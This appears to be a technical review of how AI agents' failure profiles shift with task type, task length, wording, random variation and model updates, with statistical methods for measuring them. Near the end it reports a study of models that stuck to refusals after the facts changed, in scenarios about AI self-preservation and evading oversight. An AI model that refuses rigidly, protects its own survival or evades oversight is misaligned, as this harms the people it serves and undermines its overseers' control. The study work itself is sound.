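The model failed on only three of the seven substances with several statements. Each substance had ten runs, so for the failure rate to be 43%, the model must have failed every run on those three. A forecast of 43% would be far too low for someone who mostly looks up those substances.

A developer also couldn't use the number of hazard statements to sort incoming requests, because that number is part of the answer. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest using something visible in advance, such as the size of the molecule, but they have not tested whether it predicts failure.

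Dividing tasks into smaller types might solve the problem of grouping unlike tasks together, but it leaves fewer runs in each type. If an agent passes ten runs out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), whose method Tunctürk and colleagues use, combines evidence from related types, which it calls subdomains. Estimates for subdomains with few runs rely more on evidence from the others.

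GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both passed all 20 runs on substances with one hazard statement. But the upper estimate of the failure rate on these substances was 7.6% for GPT-5-mini and 13.7% for Qwen, because the estimates borrow from results on the other substances, where Qwen had failed often. This borrowing makes sense if both types of substance test the same ability, but is otherwise misleading.

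The method also assumes that one task does not affect the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* acknowledges that agents break this assumption when memory or tools connect their tasks. For example, if a shop's agent keeps notes on each customer, a mistake left in the notes during a long request may make the customer's next address change fail. More long requests would then also cause more failures on short ones, which reweighting the old rates cannot predict.

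### Different kinds of work

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied 142 failed runs from three OpenAI models on five workloads: airline bookings, retail orders, a file system, customer relationship management (CRM) and medical records. They labelled the first part of each task that the agent got wrong. For GPT-4.1 they also give the counts, out of 30 tasks per workload:

| First failure | Airline | Retail | Files | CRM | Medical | All 150 tasks |
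|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled tool output | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Did not find needed information | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Ran out of turns or tokens | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Broke a rule of the business | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Lost track of its location | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All failures | 12 | 11 | 13 | 6 | 11 | 53 |

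Mishandled tool output is the most common failure overall, but the airline is the only workload where it ranks first without a tie. A hospital that relied on the combined profile would expect the agent to miss needed information in 9% of tasks, but the rate for medical records is 33%. These rates are rough because each workload has only 30 tasks, and some percentages in the text of *Aegis* don't match the counts. For example, Song and colleagues attribute 88% of retail failures to misuse of information the agent already had, but the table shows 6 of 11. The difference between medical records and the other workloads is still too large to be due to chance.

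The tools explain much of this. By default, the medical tool returns only part of a patient's record, and the agent often treats that part as the whole record. One CRM tool can return more than 200 customer cases, and the agent uses up its 20,000-token limit copying them out to calculate an average. Failures to navigate to the needed information made up 90–100% of the medical failures under all three models, so in that workload the environment predicted the failure category better than the choice of model did. The model made more difference in the file-system workload, where failures to follow instructions made up 40% of failures for GPT-4.1 and 89% for o3.

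Combining the workloads hides these differences between them. Failures to gather information, including losing track of location, account for a similar share of all failures in the three models (30%, 27% and 29%), but each figure averages a workload where nearly every failure is of this kind with others where almost none are.

Even "calculate an average" may be too coarse a task type. Song and colleagues found that a model got a calculation wrong during a full task but consistently got it right when given only the numbers it needed. They blame the other material in the agent's context, such as instructions and earlier tool results. A developer who tested each operation alone would therefore underestimate how often it fails within a longer job.

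In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) tested teams of agents whose roles and connections an algorithm had chosen using up to 100 examples from one domain. They then applied each team, unchanged, to five other domains.

A team of agents built with the AgentDropout method on yes-or-no questions answered 72.5% of them correctly, but only 0.6% of legal questions and 0.1% of science questions. It kept answering true or false when the question called for something else. Nobody could have predicted this failure from a profile measured on yes-or-no questions, where answering true or false does no harm.

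A less extreme result shows why the split into two parts is useful. So and colleagues report that a team built for legal questions had 63.5% accuracy on legal questions but averaged 55.8% in five other domains, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting. The teams built for those five domains averaged only 56.3% on them, so about 7.2 points of the 7.7-point drop come from the other questions being harder, and only about half a point comes from using a legal team to answer them.

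So and colleagues also had a model label 100 runs of teams transferred to a new domain, using MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures. Six categories related to roles and communication accounted for 59.1% of the errors. They conclude that a change of domain mainly causes these kinds of failures. But they don't give the same breakdown for teams working in their original domain, so the share might have been just as high before the transfer.

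Their swapping experiment is better evidence. Replacing a team's roles with ones from another domain, while keeping its connections, lowered accuracy by 13.0 points on average, compared with 1.2 points for replacing only the connections. The roles do seem to be what transfers badly, although this experiment measured accuracy, not the kinds of failure.

### Whether longer tasks fail in different ways

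Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, but this alone does not change which failure is most common. Suppose each step has a fixed chance h_k of causing failure k, the chances add up to h, and the first failure ends the run. The chance that a task of n steps ends in failure k is then

q_k(n) = (h_k / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ⁿ]

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a planning failure and a 0.4% chance of a tool failure at each step, and either one ends the task, then a 10-step task ends in a planning failure 1.0% of the time and in a tool failure 3.9% of the time. For a 100-step task, the rates are 7.9% and 31.5%. Both rise about eightfold, and tool failures remain 80% of the total. The shares change only if the per-step chances vary with the length of the task or the position of the step, or if some failures can happen only once per task, such as misreading the request.

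There is evidence that the chances of error at each step vary with task length. *seqBench* (2025) tested models on problems that required planning a path through rooms and collecting keys. On longer problems, models made their first error more often even at the earliest steps, which a fixed chance per step can't explain. One model, Llama-4 Maverick, rarely invented rooms or facts at any length, but it left out more of the necessary steps as problems got longer.

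For agents, the main evidence comes from the HORIZON benchmark. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure a task's length by the smallest number of actions that could complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't count. Buying headphones for under $200, for example, takes at least eight actions. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks in four domains: the web, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms.

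With GPT-5 models planning for the robot arms, the success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer. If every step had the same independent chance of failure, the drop from 92.6% to 40.7% would require a task about twelve times as long, and the first extension probably added far less than that.

Wang and colleagues also claim "a structural shift in failure composition", with planning and memory failures becoming dominant as tasks lengthen. They used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs reached a kappa of 0.61, and the model's agreement with one annotator was 0.84. Their appendix gives enough to work out planning failures in each domain, both as a share and as a rate:

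| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | Planning share of failures | Planning failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 767 | 582 | 74.9% | 56.8% |
| Operating systems | 2,146 | 1,282 | 36.7% | 21.9% |
| Databases | 84 | 53 | 79.3% | 50.0% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 78 | 94.9% | 54.8% |

These differences between domains are large, but Wang and colleagues break the failures down only by domain and model, not by task length. Their data would also make it hard to compare short and long tasks. For the web and operating systems, they started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a first run, so there would be few short-task failures to compare with the long ones. For the robot arms, all but about four of the 78 failures were planning errors, so the share of each failure type could vary little with length.

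Some change with task length follows from the definitions, because three of the seven categories (forgetting an earlier instruction, running out of memory and accumulating earlier errors) can occur only in fairly long runs. But not all three dominate in the appendix's figures. Accumulated errors appear only in operating-system tasks, at 0.1% of failures. Forgetting and false assumptions together make up about 2.5% of the GPT model's failures and 4.4% of the Claude model's. In the main text, memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions account for 27.5% of failures combined, but the appendix's figures for the two models work out at about 15%.

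Forgetting may often cause planning errors, and Wang and colleagues describe their categories as overlapping. A run in which the agent forgot a restriction and then planned badly might well be labeled a planning failure, which makes the planning share harder to interpret. HORIZON is good evidence that failure rates rise with task length. Its claim that the kinds of failure also change is plausible, but it needs a table of failure categories by task length to support it.

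The task mix also affects HORIZON's comparison of models. Planning errors make up 64.9% of the GPT model's failures and 46.5% of the Claude model's, but only the GPT data includes failures on database and robot tasks, where planning errors are especially common. Without those tasks, the GPT figure drops to about 62%, so the mix explains only a small part of the gap between the models.

Even a table of categories by length could mislead, because labellers may make more mistakes on longer runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find the first error in an agent's trajectory. Their accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of trajectories in each dataset. If a labeller misses an early planning error in a long run and blames a later tool call, tool failures will seem to increase with length even if their true rate stays the same. A developer could check for this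 by having people label samples of short and long runs, then comparing the labeller's mistakes on each.

The failure profile also depends on whether the labeller counts every mistake or only the first. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified every mistake in each failed run and separated new faults from the consequences of earlier ones. Errors in actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, were the largest group, but only 35% of them were new faults. An early fault has more time to cause such errors in a longer run, so a profile that counts every mistake could shift towards action errors even if the initial faults are of the same kinds as before. Counting only the first mistake avoids this, but in about 43% of the failed runs, problems built up gradually and no single mistake decided the outcome.

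## How wording and chance change the profile

The same agent can succeed at a request in one run and fail at the same request in the next. The result may also change when a customer rewords the request. Both kinds of variation can make a measured profile differ from the one customers will see, but developers have to handle them in different ways.

The chance that a task of type x ends in failure k is an average over the ways people word it:

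q_k(x) = Σ_w p(w|x) q_k(x, w)

Here p(w|x) is the share of those requests that use wording w, and q_k(x, w) is the chance of failure k with that wording. Suppose half the customers who want a partial cancellation write "cancel the hose" and half write "take the hose off my order". If the agent plans badly in 30% of the "cancel" runs and 12% of the "take off" runs, the overall rate is 21%. A developer who tested only "cancel the hose" would get about 30%. More runs would reduce the error due to chance and bring the figure closer to 30%, but the developer would have to test more wordings to reduce the error due to wording.

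### Why identical requests end differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking at random among the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. Computers round off decimals, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly changes the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can decide between them. The chosen token then changes the odds for every later token, because the model bases each choice on the text so far.

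Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much success rates vary between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from GitHub. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination through all the tasks ten times, which gave 60,000 trajectories. The gap in success rate between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero made runs diverge later (in one case, the median point of first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th) but did not make success rates steadier.

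In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django, which splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and inserted its new code where it broke the syntax. In the second, it looked through the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded. If the agent had kept reading in the second run until it reached its step limit, a labeller would have put the first run under faulty edits and the second under exhausted step limits, even though the agent and task were the same.

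The example makes one phrase look decisive, which may be misleading. Runs of the same task nearly always diverge within the first 1% of their length, and most of those differences must not affect the outcome, because many tasks end the same way every time. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent with a 68% success rate attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28. With a 68% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded every time on only about 7 tasks.

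*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues that agents drift gradually from the usual successful sequence of tool calls, rather than because of a single early mistake. Both accounts could be right if an early difference makes later errors more likely. This is hard to check because labellers rarely agree on where a run went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, three judging models picked the same step in only 3 of 57 trajectories.

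Some agents vary much more than others from run to run. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking up several documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where a model took at most two sequences and 41–65% where it took four or more. Difficulty seems to explain a good part of this gap, since hard questions produce both errors and variety. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between variety and accuracy disappeared for Claude and weakened for the other models.

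Vague wording can make runs less repeatable. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents scored 0.52 on one measure of consistency when the task was ambiguous and 0.72 when it was well structured. That difference was larger than any between the six models.

### Whether the same failures come back

Rabanser and colleagues measure how repeatable an agent's results are with

C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

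where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the agent's success rate over repeated runs of task t. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five end the same way, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, all at temperature zero where the model allowed it, they found only modest scores. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task.

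This measure counts only success and failure. An agent that fails the same task five times in five different ways gets a perfect 1, although its failure profile would be different each time.

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) give more direct evidence about categories. They had 12 agents answer 300 questions about cause and effect, most of which required analysing data, and repeated the exercise three times. They then sorted the failures by fixed rules rather than a labeller's judgement. A run with no usable answer counted as a tool failure, a wrong choice among set answers as a reasoning failure, and a badly wrong number as a data-science failure.

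The mix of failures barely changed over the three repetitions, with tool failures at about 5% of the total. The individual failures were much less stable:

| Kind of failure | Recurred in all three runs |
|---|---|
| Data science | 51.9% |
| Reasoning | 35.6% |
| Tool use | 8.3% |

A failure profile can therefore hold steady even when nobody can predict which tasks will fail. A steady profile is enough to forecast the number of failures, but a developer needs to know more to choose a repair. Rerunning the task would probably get past most of the tool failures, but about half of the data-science failures would remain after two more attempts.

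Some of the stability in the mix of failures comes from the rules for categorizing them. Leban and colleagues used the same questions each time, and a yes-or-no question can't produce a badly wrong number. A steady mix would have been more surprising if the rules had depended on what the agent did.

*Memphis* (2026) looks at what agents did in a simulated job that included finding lights and putting them on stands. An agent called Sol faced the same numbered starting conditions in three rounds. In all three, it stopped looking for lights under condition 13 and improvised stands under condition 14. This suggests that a particular situation can quite reliably bring out a particular kind of failure. But there were only 15 such runs, and two models that labelled them independently both marked more failures than the researchers had.

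Chance also seems to matter less for the strongest models. On the 34 questions with set answers in the more realistic of the two *CausalDS* exams, GPT-6 Astra got every question right at least once in three runs and 94% of them right all three times. Qwen 3.6 35B got 82% right at least once and 56% right all three times.

### How many runs a rate needs

If 10 of 500 runs end in a planning failure, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. A common way to calculate the range, the Wilson interval, is

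[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 failures in 500 runs, it goes from about 1.1% to 3.6%.

Smaller tests give much wider intervals. The garden-hose category had 6 failures in 115 runs, a rate of 5.2%, with an interval from 2.4% to 10.9%. The earlier forecast of 520 misaligned plans in 10,000 requests should therefore have been a range of 240 to 1,090, even if the new requests resembled the old ones perfectly.

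A category with no failures may still have a rate above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 3/n is a convenient upper limit when n is more than about 30. No retail runs fell into two of the nine categories that Barke and colleagues used. With 115 runs, either category could still have a rate as high as 2.6%, or 260 failures in 10,000 requests.

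Comparing two rates takes more runs than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Reliably detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 runs per condition. A developer with 500 runs of each version would miss the doubling more than half the time.

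All these figures assume that every run is a separate task. Running the same task again adds less information, because an agent that failed it once is likely to fail it again. If ρ is the proportion of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks, then T tasks with K runs each are worth about

TK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

separate tasks. The 150 tasks with eight runs each make 1,200 runs. The published counts imply that ρ was at least 0.6, so for predicting success on new tasks, those runs were worth no more than about 230 separate tasks.

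For the same reason, the variation in score between reruns of a fixed test understates the uncertainty about new tasks. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested at temperature zero solved 20.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points between runs. If each run had used 500 new tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been about 1.8 points.

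### Testing many categories at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Someone who tests all 14 of MAST's failure modes after an update has roughly a 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51% chance of at least one false alarm. (The exact figure depends on how the categories are related, since a run that moves from one to another changes two counts at once.)

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 14 modes is tested at 0.36%. This works, but detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% then takes about 2,050 runs per condition instead of 1,140. An approach that needs fewer runs is to name the category of interest before looking at the results and check any surprise in another category with new runs. Mehta does something similar, reporting most results without a correction because the study is exploratory,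 but confirming that the main comparison remains significant after correction for all four models.

When a developer repairs the category with the most failures, it can seem to improve even if the repair did nothing. Suppose ten categories all have a true failure rate of 2%, and each is tested in 500 runs. Each should have about 10 failures, but the highest count will typically be about 15 by chance. If the developer repairs that category and tests it again, its count will probably fall back to around 10 regardless, which would look like a one-third improvement. To avoid this mistake, the developer can run the old version again alongside the new one and compare only the new results.

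### Running both versions on the same tasks

Paired runs, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, make comparisons more precise because neither version can get an easier set. The developer counts the tasks that failed only with the old version (b) and those that failed only with the new one (c). Tasks with the same result in both runs cancel out. When the two versions are about equally good, the standard error of the difference in their failure rates is roughly √(b + c)/n, where n is the number of tasks.

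*ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, shows how much it can help to repeat the same tasks. GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice with nothing changed. It passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result, with about 24 going from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. The paired standard error of the difference in pass rates is √48/278, or 2.5 points. With different tasks in each run it would have been 4.2 points, and reducing it to 2.5 would have taken nearly three times as many tasks.

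For a single category, the benefit of pairing runs on the same tasks depends on whether the same failures recur. Suppose planning failures rise from 10 to 20 in 500 tasks. If the two runs use different tasks, a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If they use the same tasks and 8 of the original 10 fail again, 2 failures disappear and 12 new ones appear. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If none of the original 10 fail again, 10 failures disappear and 20 appear, and pairing doesn't strengthen the evidence. Pairing would help a good deal with the data-science failures in *CausalDS* and hardly at all with the tool failures.

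Paired runs also show tasks moving between categories. A task that ends in a planning failure with the old version and a tool failure with the new one leaves the overall failure rate unchanged. But some tasks change outcome even when the version stays the same. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific code, 28% of the combinations of model and task had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. A developer should therefore run the old version twice to see how many tasks change by chance before attributing negative flips (tasks that used to succeed and now fail) to the new version.

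### Rewording the request

To test the effect of wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task with the same meaning. They divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capped the ratio at 1. The ratio varied substantially between models and improved modestly in the latest ones. Most models handled technical faults, such as tools that timed out or returned errors, better than reworded instructions.

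This ratio cannot show whether failure categories changed. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 original tasks, 15 through bad plans and 5 through wrong tool calls. It also fails 20 of the reworded tasks, but 5 through bad plans and 15 through wrong tool calls. The ratio is a perfect 1, although the developer would now choose a different repair. Because the ratio is capped at 1, chance can pull it below 1 but not above, so even an agent unaffected by wording would tend to score a little below 1.

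Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models with both rewording and repetition. They used questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered each version six times. The models had no tools and gave single answers, so they were not working as agents. The top five got 96–98% right on one try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each.

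Some fall was inevitable, because a model has more chances to make an error in 16 answers than in one. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher because the errors were concentrated in certain questions.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so chance made almost no difference. Its score fell to 92.4% only when it had to answer all four differently worded versions of a question correctly. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed every time and half from questions it missed only sometimes.

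A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that version and 11 in total on the other three. A test that included only that version would have made the models look far worse at this kind of question than a test that included any one of the others.

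However, besides rewording the questions, Kelly and colleagues renamed objects, rearranged pictures and sometimes changed the correct answer. They also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. They found that 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, but they did not compare the causes between versions of a question. Their results show that small changes affect how often models fail, but not whether the kinds of failure change too.

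### Whether wording changes the kind of failure

*Clarify Before Executing* (2026) comes closer to answering this. It tested agents that operate 3D-modelling tools on requests with three sorts of flaw, and counted the reasons for failure under each:

| Flaw in the request | Most common reason for failure |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous, such as "create something" | The agent got stuck and never settled on a course of action |
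| Missing information | Wrong path to an input file (69 failures, 32.7%) |
| Mistaken details | Wrong parameters and getting stuck (63 failures each, 32.6%) |

The leading category changed each time, so a developer who tested only ambiguous requests would have worked on the wrong problem for customers who leave out details. These figures are shares of failures, so they don't show whether any category's rate rose or fell. The link between the type of request and the type of failure is also partly built into the requests, because an agent that never receives a file's location can hardly avoid getting the path wrong. Leaving out information changes the request itself, not just its wording.

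*The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) varied the record of earlier work given to Claude Opus 4.5 in an environment whose tools changed over time, while keeping the request the same. With no record or the full record, the agent's most common failure was not calling a tool it needed. With a summary, failures shifted towards not discovering that a tool existed, possibly because the summary described tools as they used to be. This suggests that a developer who shortens an agent's context to save money could change its failure profile without changing the model or the tasks.

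Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, examined why models stick to a cautious action after new facts have made it harmful. For example, waiting for a human to review a suspicious process is sensible until a monitor shows the process encrypting the company's files. They collected 121 written explanations from 11 models that had failed in this way and had another model check them for certain features. The most common feature was categorical refusal, in which the model ruled out a type of action whatever the situation.

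| Scenario group | Failures examined | With a categorical refusal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own survival against human safety | 35 | 49% | 33–64% |
| Competing claims on a resource | 35 | 86% | 71–94% |
| Keeping a goal by evading oversight | 51 | 88% | 77–95% |

The kind of failure seems to depend on the scenario. The samples are small, but the interval for the survival scenarios does not overlap with the others. The mix of models could have produced some of the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 21 of the 121 failures, all of which contained a categorical refusal, and it failed more often in the resource and oversight scenarios. But even if all 21 came from those two groups, 54 of the remaining 65 failures there (83%) would still contain a categorical refusal.

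These percentages do not measure the effect of wording, because the groups contain different dilemmas and the updates change the facts. The features can also overlap, so they do not add up like the categories in a profile.

Choi and Kwon also tested the effect of changing a single clause. They gave seven models the same scenarios and updates, but told them the update was verified, told them it was unverified, or didn't mention verification. The models stuck to the harmful action 25.0% of the time with no clause, 22.5% with "verified" and 44.4% with "unverified". For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 17.2% with no clause to 78.1% with "unverified". One word can change how often a failure occurs, although "unverified" does give a model some reason to disregard the update. The test measured only how often the models stuck to the harmful action, so it cannot show whether their reasons changed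 as well.

None of these studies keeps the meaning of an agent's request fixed, changes only the wording, and counts the failures in each category. A developer could run this test with a few rewordings of each task, several runs of every version, and labellers who don't know which version they are reading. The repeated runs are essential because results also vary by chance. GPT-5 mini's results changed for 17.3% of tasks with no rewording, so if two runs with different wordings end differently for 20% of tasks, most of that difference could be chance. Detecting a category of failure doubling from 2% to 4% of tasks would take about 1,140 tasks in each wording, or somewhat fewer if the same tasks tend to fail each time.

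## How replacing the model or its software changes the profile

Developers often judge a new model by its average score, but that score can rise while the model starts failing tasks that the old one handled. Suppose the old version of an agent passes 800 of 1,000 tasks and the new version passes 850. The new version gains 90 tasks that the old one failed and loses 40 that the old one passed. The 40 lost tasks are negative flips, and the negative flip rate is their share of the old version's successes:

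40 / 800 = 5%

Some researchers divide by all tasks instead, which gives 4% here. The two figures differ much more when the old version fails most of its tasks.

The failure profile can change far more than the average does. Suppose the old version failed 200 tasks, 120 because of bad plans and 80 because of wrong tool calls. If the new version solves 90 of the tasks that used to fail because of bad plans, but fails 40 that the old version solved, all because of wrong tool calls, then planning failures drop from 120 to 30 and tool failures rise from 80 to 120. A developer still using the old profile would keep working on planning, which now causes only a fifth of the failures.

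In general, the number of failures in category k changes by

Δn_k = L_k − G_k + M_k

Here L_k is the number of tasks that used to pass and now end in failure k, G_k is the number that used to end in failure k and now pass, and M_k is the net number that moved into k from other categories. The change in the number of tool failures is 40 − 0 + 0 = 40, and the change in planning failures is 0 − 90 + 0 = −90. The developer can learn only the total drop of 50 failures from the average score.

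### How many correct answers an update loses

Most measurements of negative flips come from models that give single answers, without tools or several steps. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models on six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, GSM8K and MATH are mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming. Each version answered each question once, at temperature zero. Sheng and Lu studied six updates but treated one, from Llama 2 to the much stronger Llama 3, as a special case. The other five had these negative flip rates, in per cent:

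| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

The average score rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The new Mistral model's overall score rose by 1.8 points, but it failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems that the old one had solved.

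Some of these losses are probably on questions the old model had guessed correctly. The older Qwen 2.5 model got 33% of GPQA's questions right, and guessing among four options would give 25%. If it knew the answer to about 10% of the questions and guessed the rest, two-thirds of its correct answers were lucky. A new model that knew the same answers but guessed afresh on the rest would get three-quarters of those lucky ones wrong, for a negative flip rate of about 50%. The actual rate was 41.5%. On GSM8K, the old model solved about nine problems in ten, so luck matters less there, and the new model failed only 2.6% of the problems the old one had solved.

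Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would predict the flips. The new model's confidence in its answer worked best on multiple-choice questions and the easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same text often helped. No signal was best for every task and update. On MMLU-Pro, confidence ranked a flipped answer as riskier than a preserved one 82–85% of the time. That comparison covers only questions the old model got right, which a developer usually can't identify in deployment. Over all questions, the figure fell to 59–63%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

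Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. For one update, ranking questions by confidence caught 40% of the flips on GSM8K. For another, it caught none of the flips on HumanEval, where comparing the two versions caught 29%. The researchers chose these signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose beforehand would probably do worse.

Larger commercial models lose correct answers too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human grades with those from successive versions of four model families. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, using two prompts. The UMBRELA prompt asks for a grade directly. The EXAM prompt asks the model to rate how well the passage answers a fixed list of questions, and the grade is calculated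 from those ratings.

With UMBRELA, the loss was 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash and 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. The 28.0% appears to be a share of all passages graded. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the old model's correct grades, but losing 28% of those could have lowered the share of grades that matched the human one by at most 17 points, and it fell by 20 and 22 points on the two sets of queries. If the percentages are shares of all passages, GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of the grades GPT-4o Mini got right, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about 5% of those 3.7 Flash got right.

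With EXAM, the switch to GPT-5 Mini turned 11.5% of all grades from correct to wrong, a loss of about a quarter of the correct ones, even though the overall score went up. Whether a developer kept the new model would have depended on which of the two prompts they tested it with. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, the loss was larger with EXAM than with UMBRELA. The update lost 22.6% of all grades with UMBRELA, but it must have lost at least about a third with EXAM, because the share that matched the human grades fell by 33 and 36 points on the two sets of queries.

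The prompt also affected which kinds of error the updates introduced. Gemini 3.8 Flash read the reasoning behind thousands of lost grades in its own family and assigned each a cause:

| Cause of the lost grade | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on one keyword or detail | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| Graded a marginally relevant passage as irrelevant | 0.8% | 33.3% |
| Gave a grade that contradicted its own sound reasoning | 0.6% | 18.3% |

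These are shares of losses, and some categories overlap. Yu and colleagues have a separate label for applying the criteria too strictly, which could cover many passages in the table's middle row. But a large difference remains when the two labels for strictness are combined, with 15% of the losses under UMBRELA and 42% under EXAM. The researchers checked only 50 of the model's explanations by hand, though differences this large would remain even with a fair number of errors.

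### Requirements nobody wrote down

Updates can also change behaviour that a developer never asked for but had come to rely on. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten requirements and left out the other ten. The researchers measured how often the output met each requirement, stated or not, across three releases of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3.

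Models often met unstated requirements, but less reliably after an update. Performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. When one GPT-4o release from 2024 replaced another, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Performance fell by some amount in 22.9% of all cases, but each test had only about 100 examples, so many of the small declines could be due to chance.

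A failure profile can miss failures that a new model introduces, because developers tend to write categories for failures they have already seen. If the old model always warned travellers about visas, nobody would have needed a category for missing warnings. Developers could state every requirement in the prompt, but Yang and colleagues found that performance could fall by 19% as they added more requirements.

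### From single answers to agents

An update that breaks a small share of answers could break a larger share of an agent's runs, because each run depends on many answers. If a task needs ten correct answers in a row, and an update gives each an independent 5% chance of going wrong, about 40% of the runs that used to succeed would now fail. The real figure could be much lower, because agents can notice a bad step and correct it.

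Agents also fail by chance more often, and a count of flips includes those failures. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran each model four times on 69 programming tasks. Gemini 4 Argon solved 19 of the tasks at least once but succeeded in only 28 of its 276 runs. These totals imply that if it solved a task in one run, it had a 57% to 79% chance of failing the same task in another. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17 tasks at least once and succeeded in 49 runs, which puts its chance at 14% to 36%.
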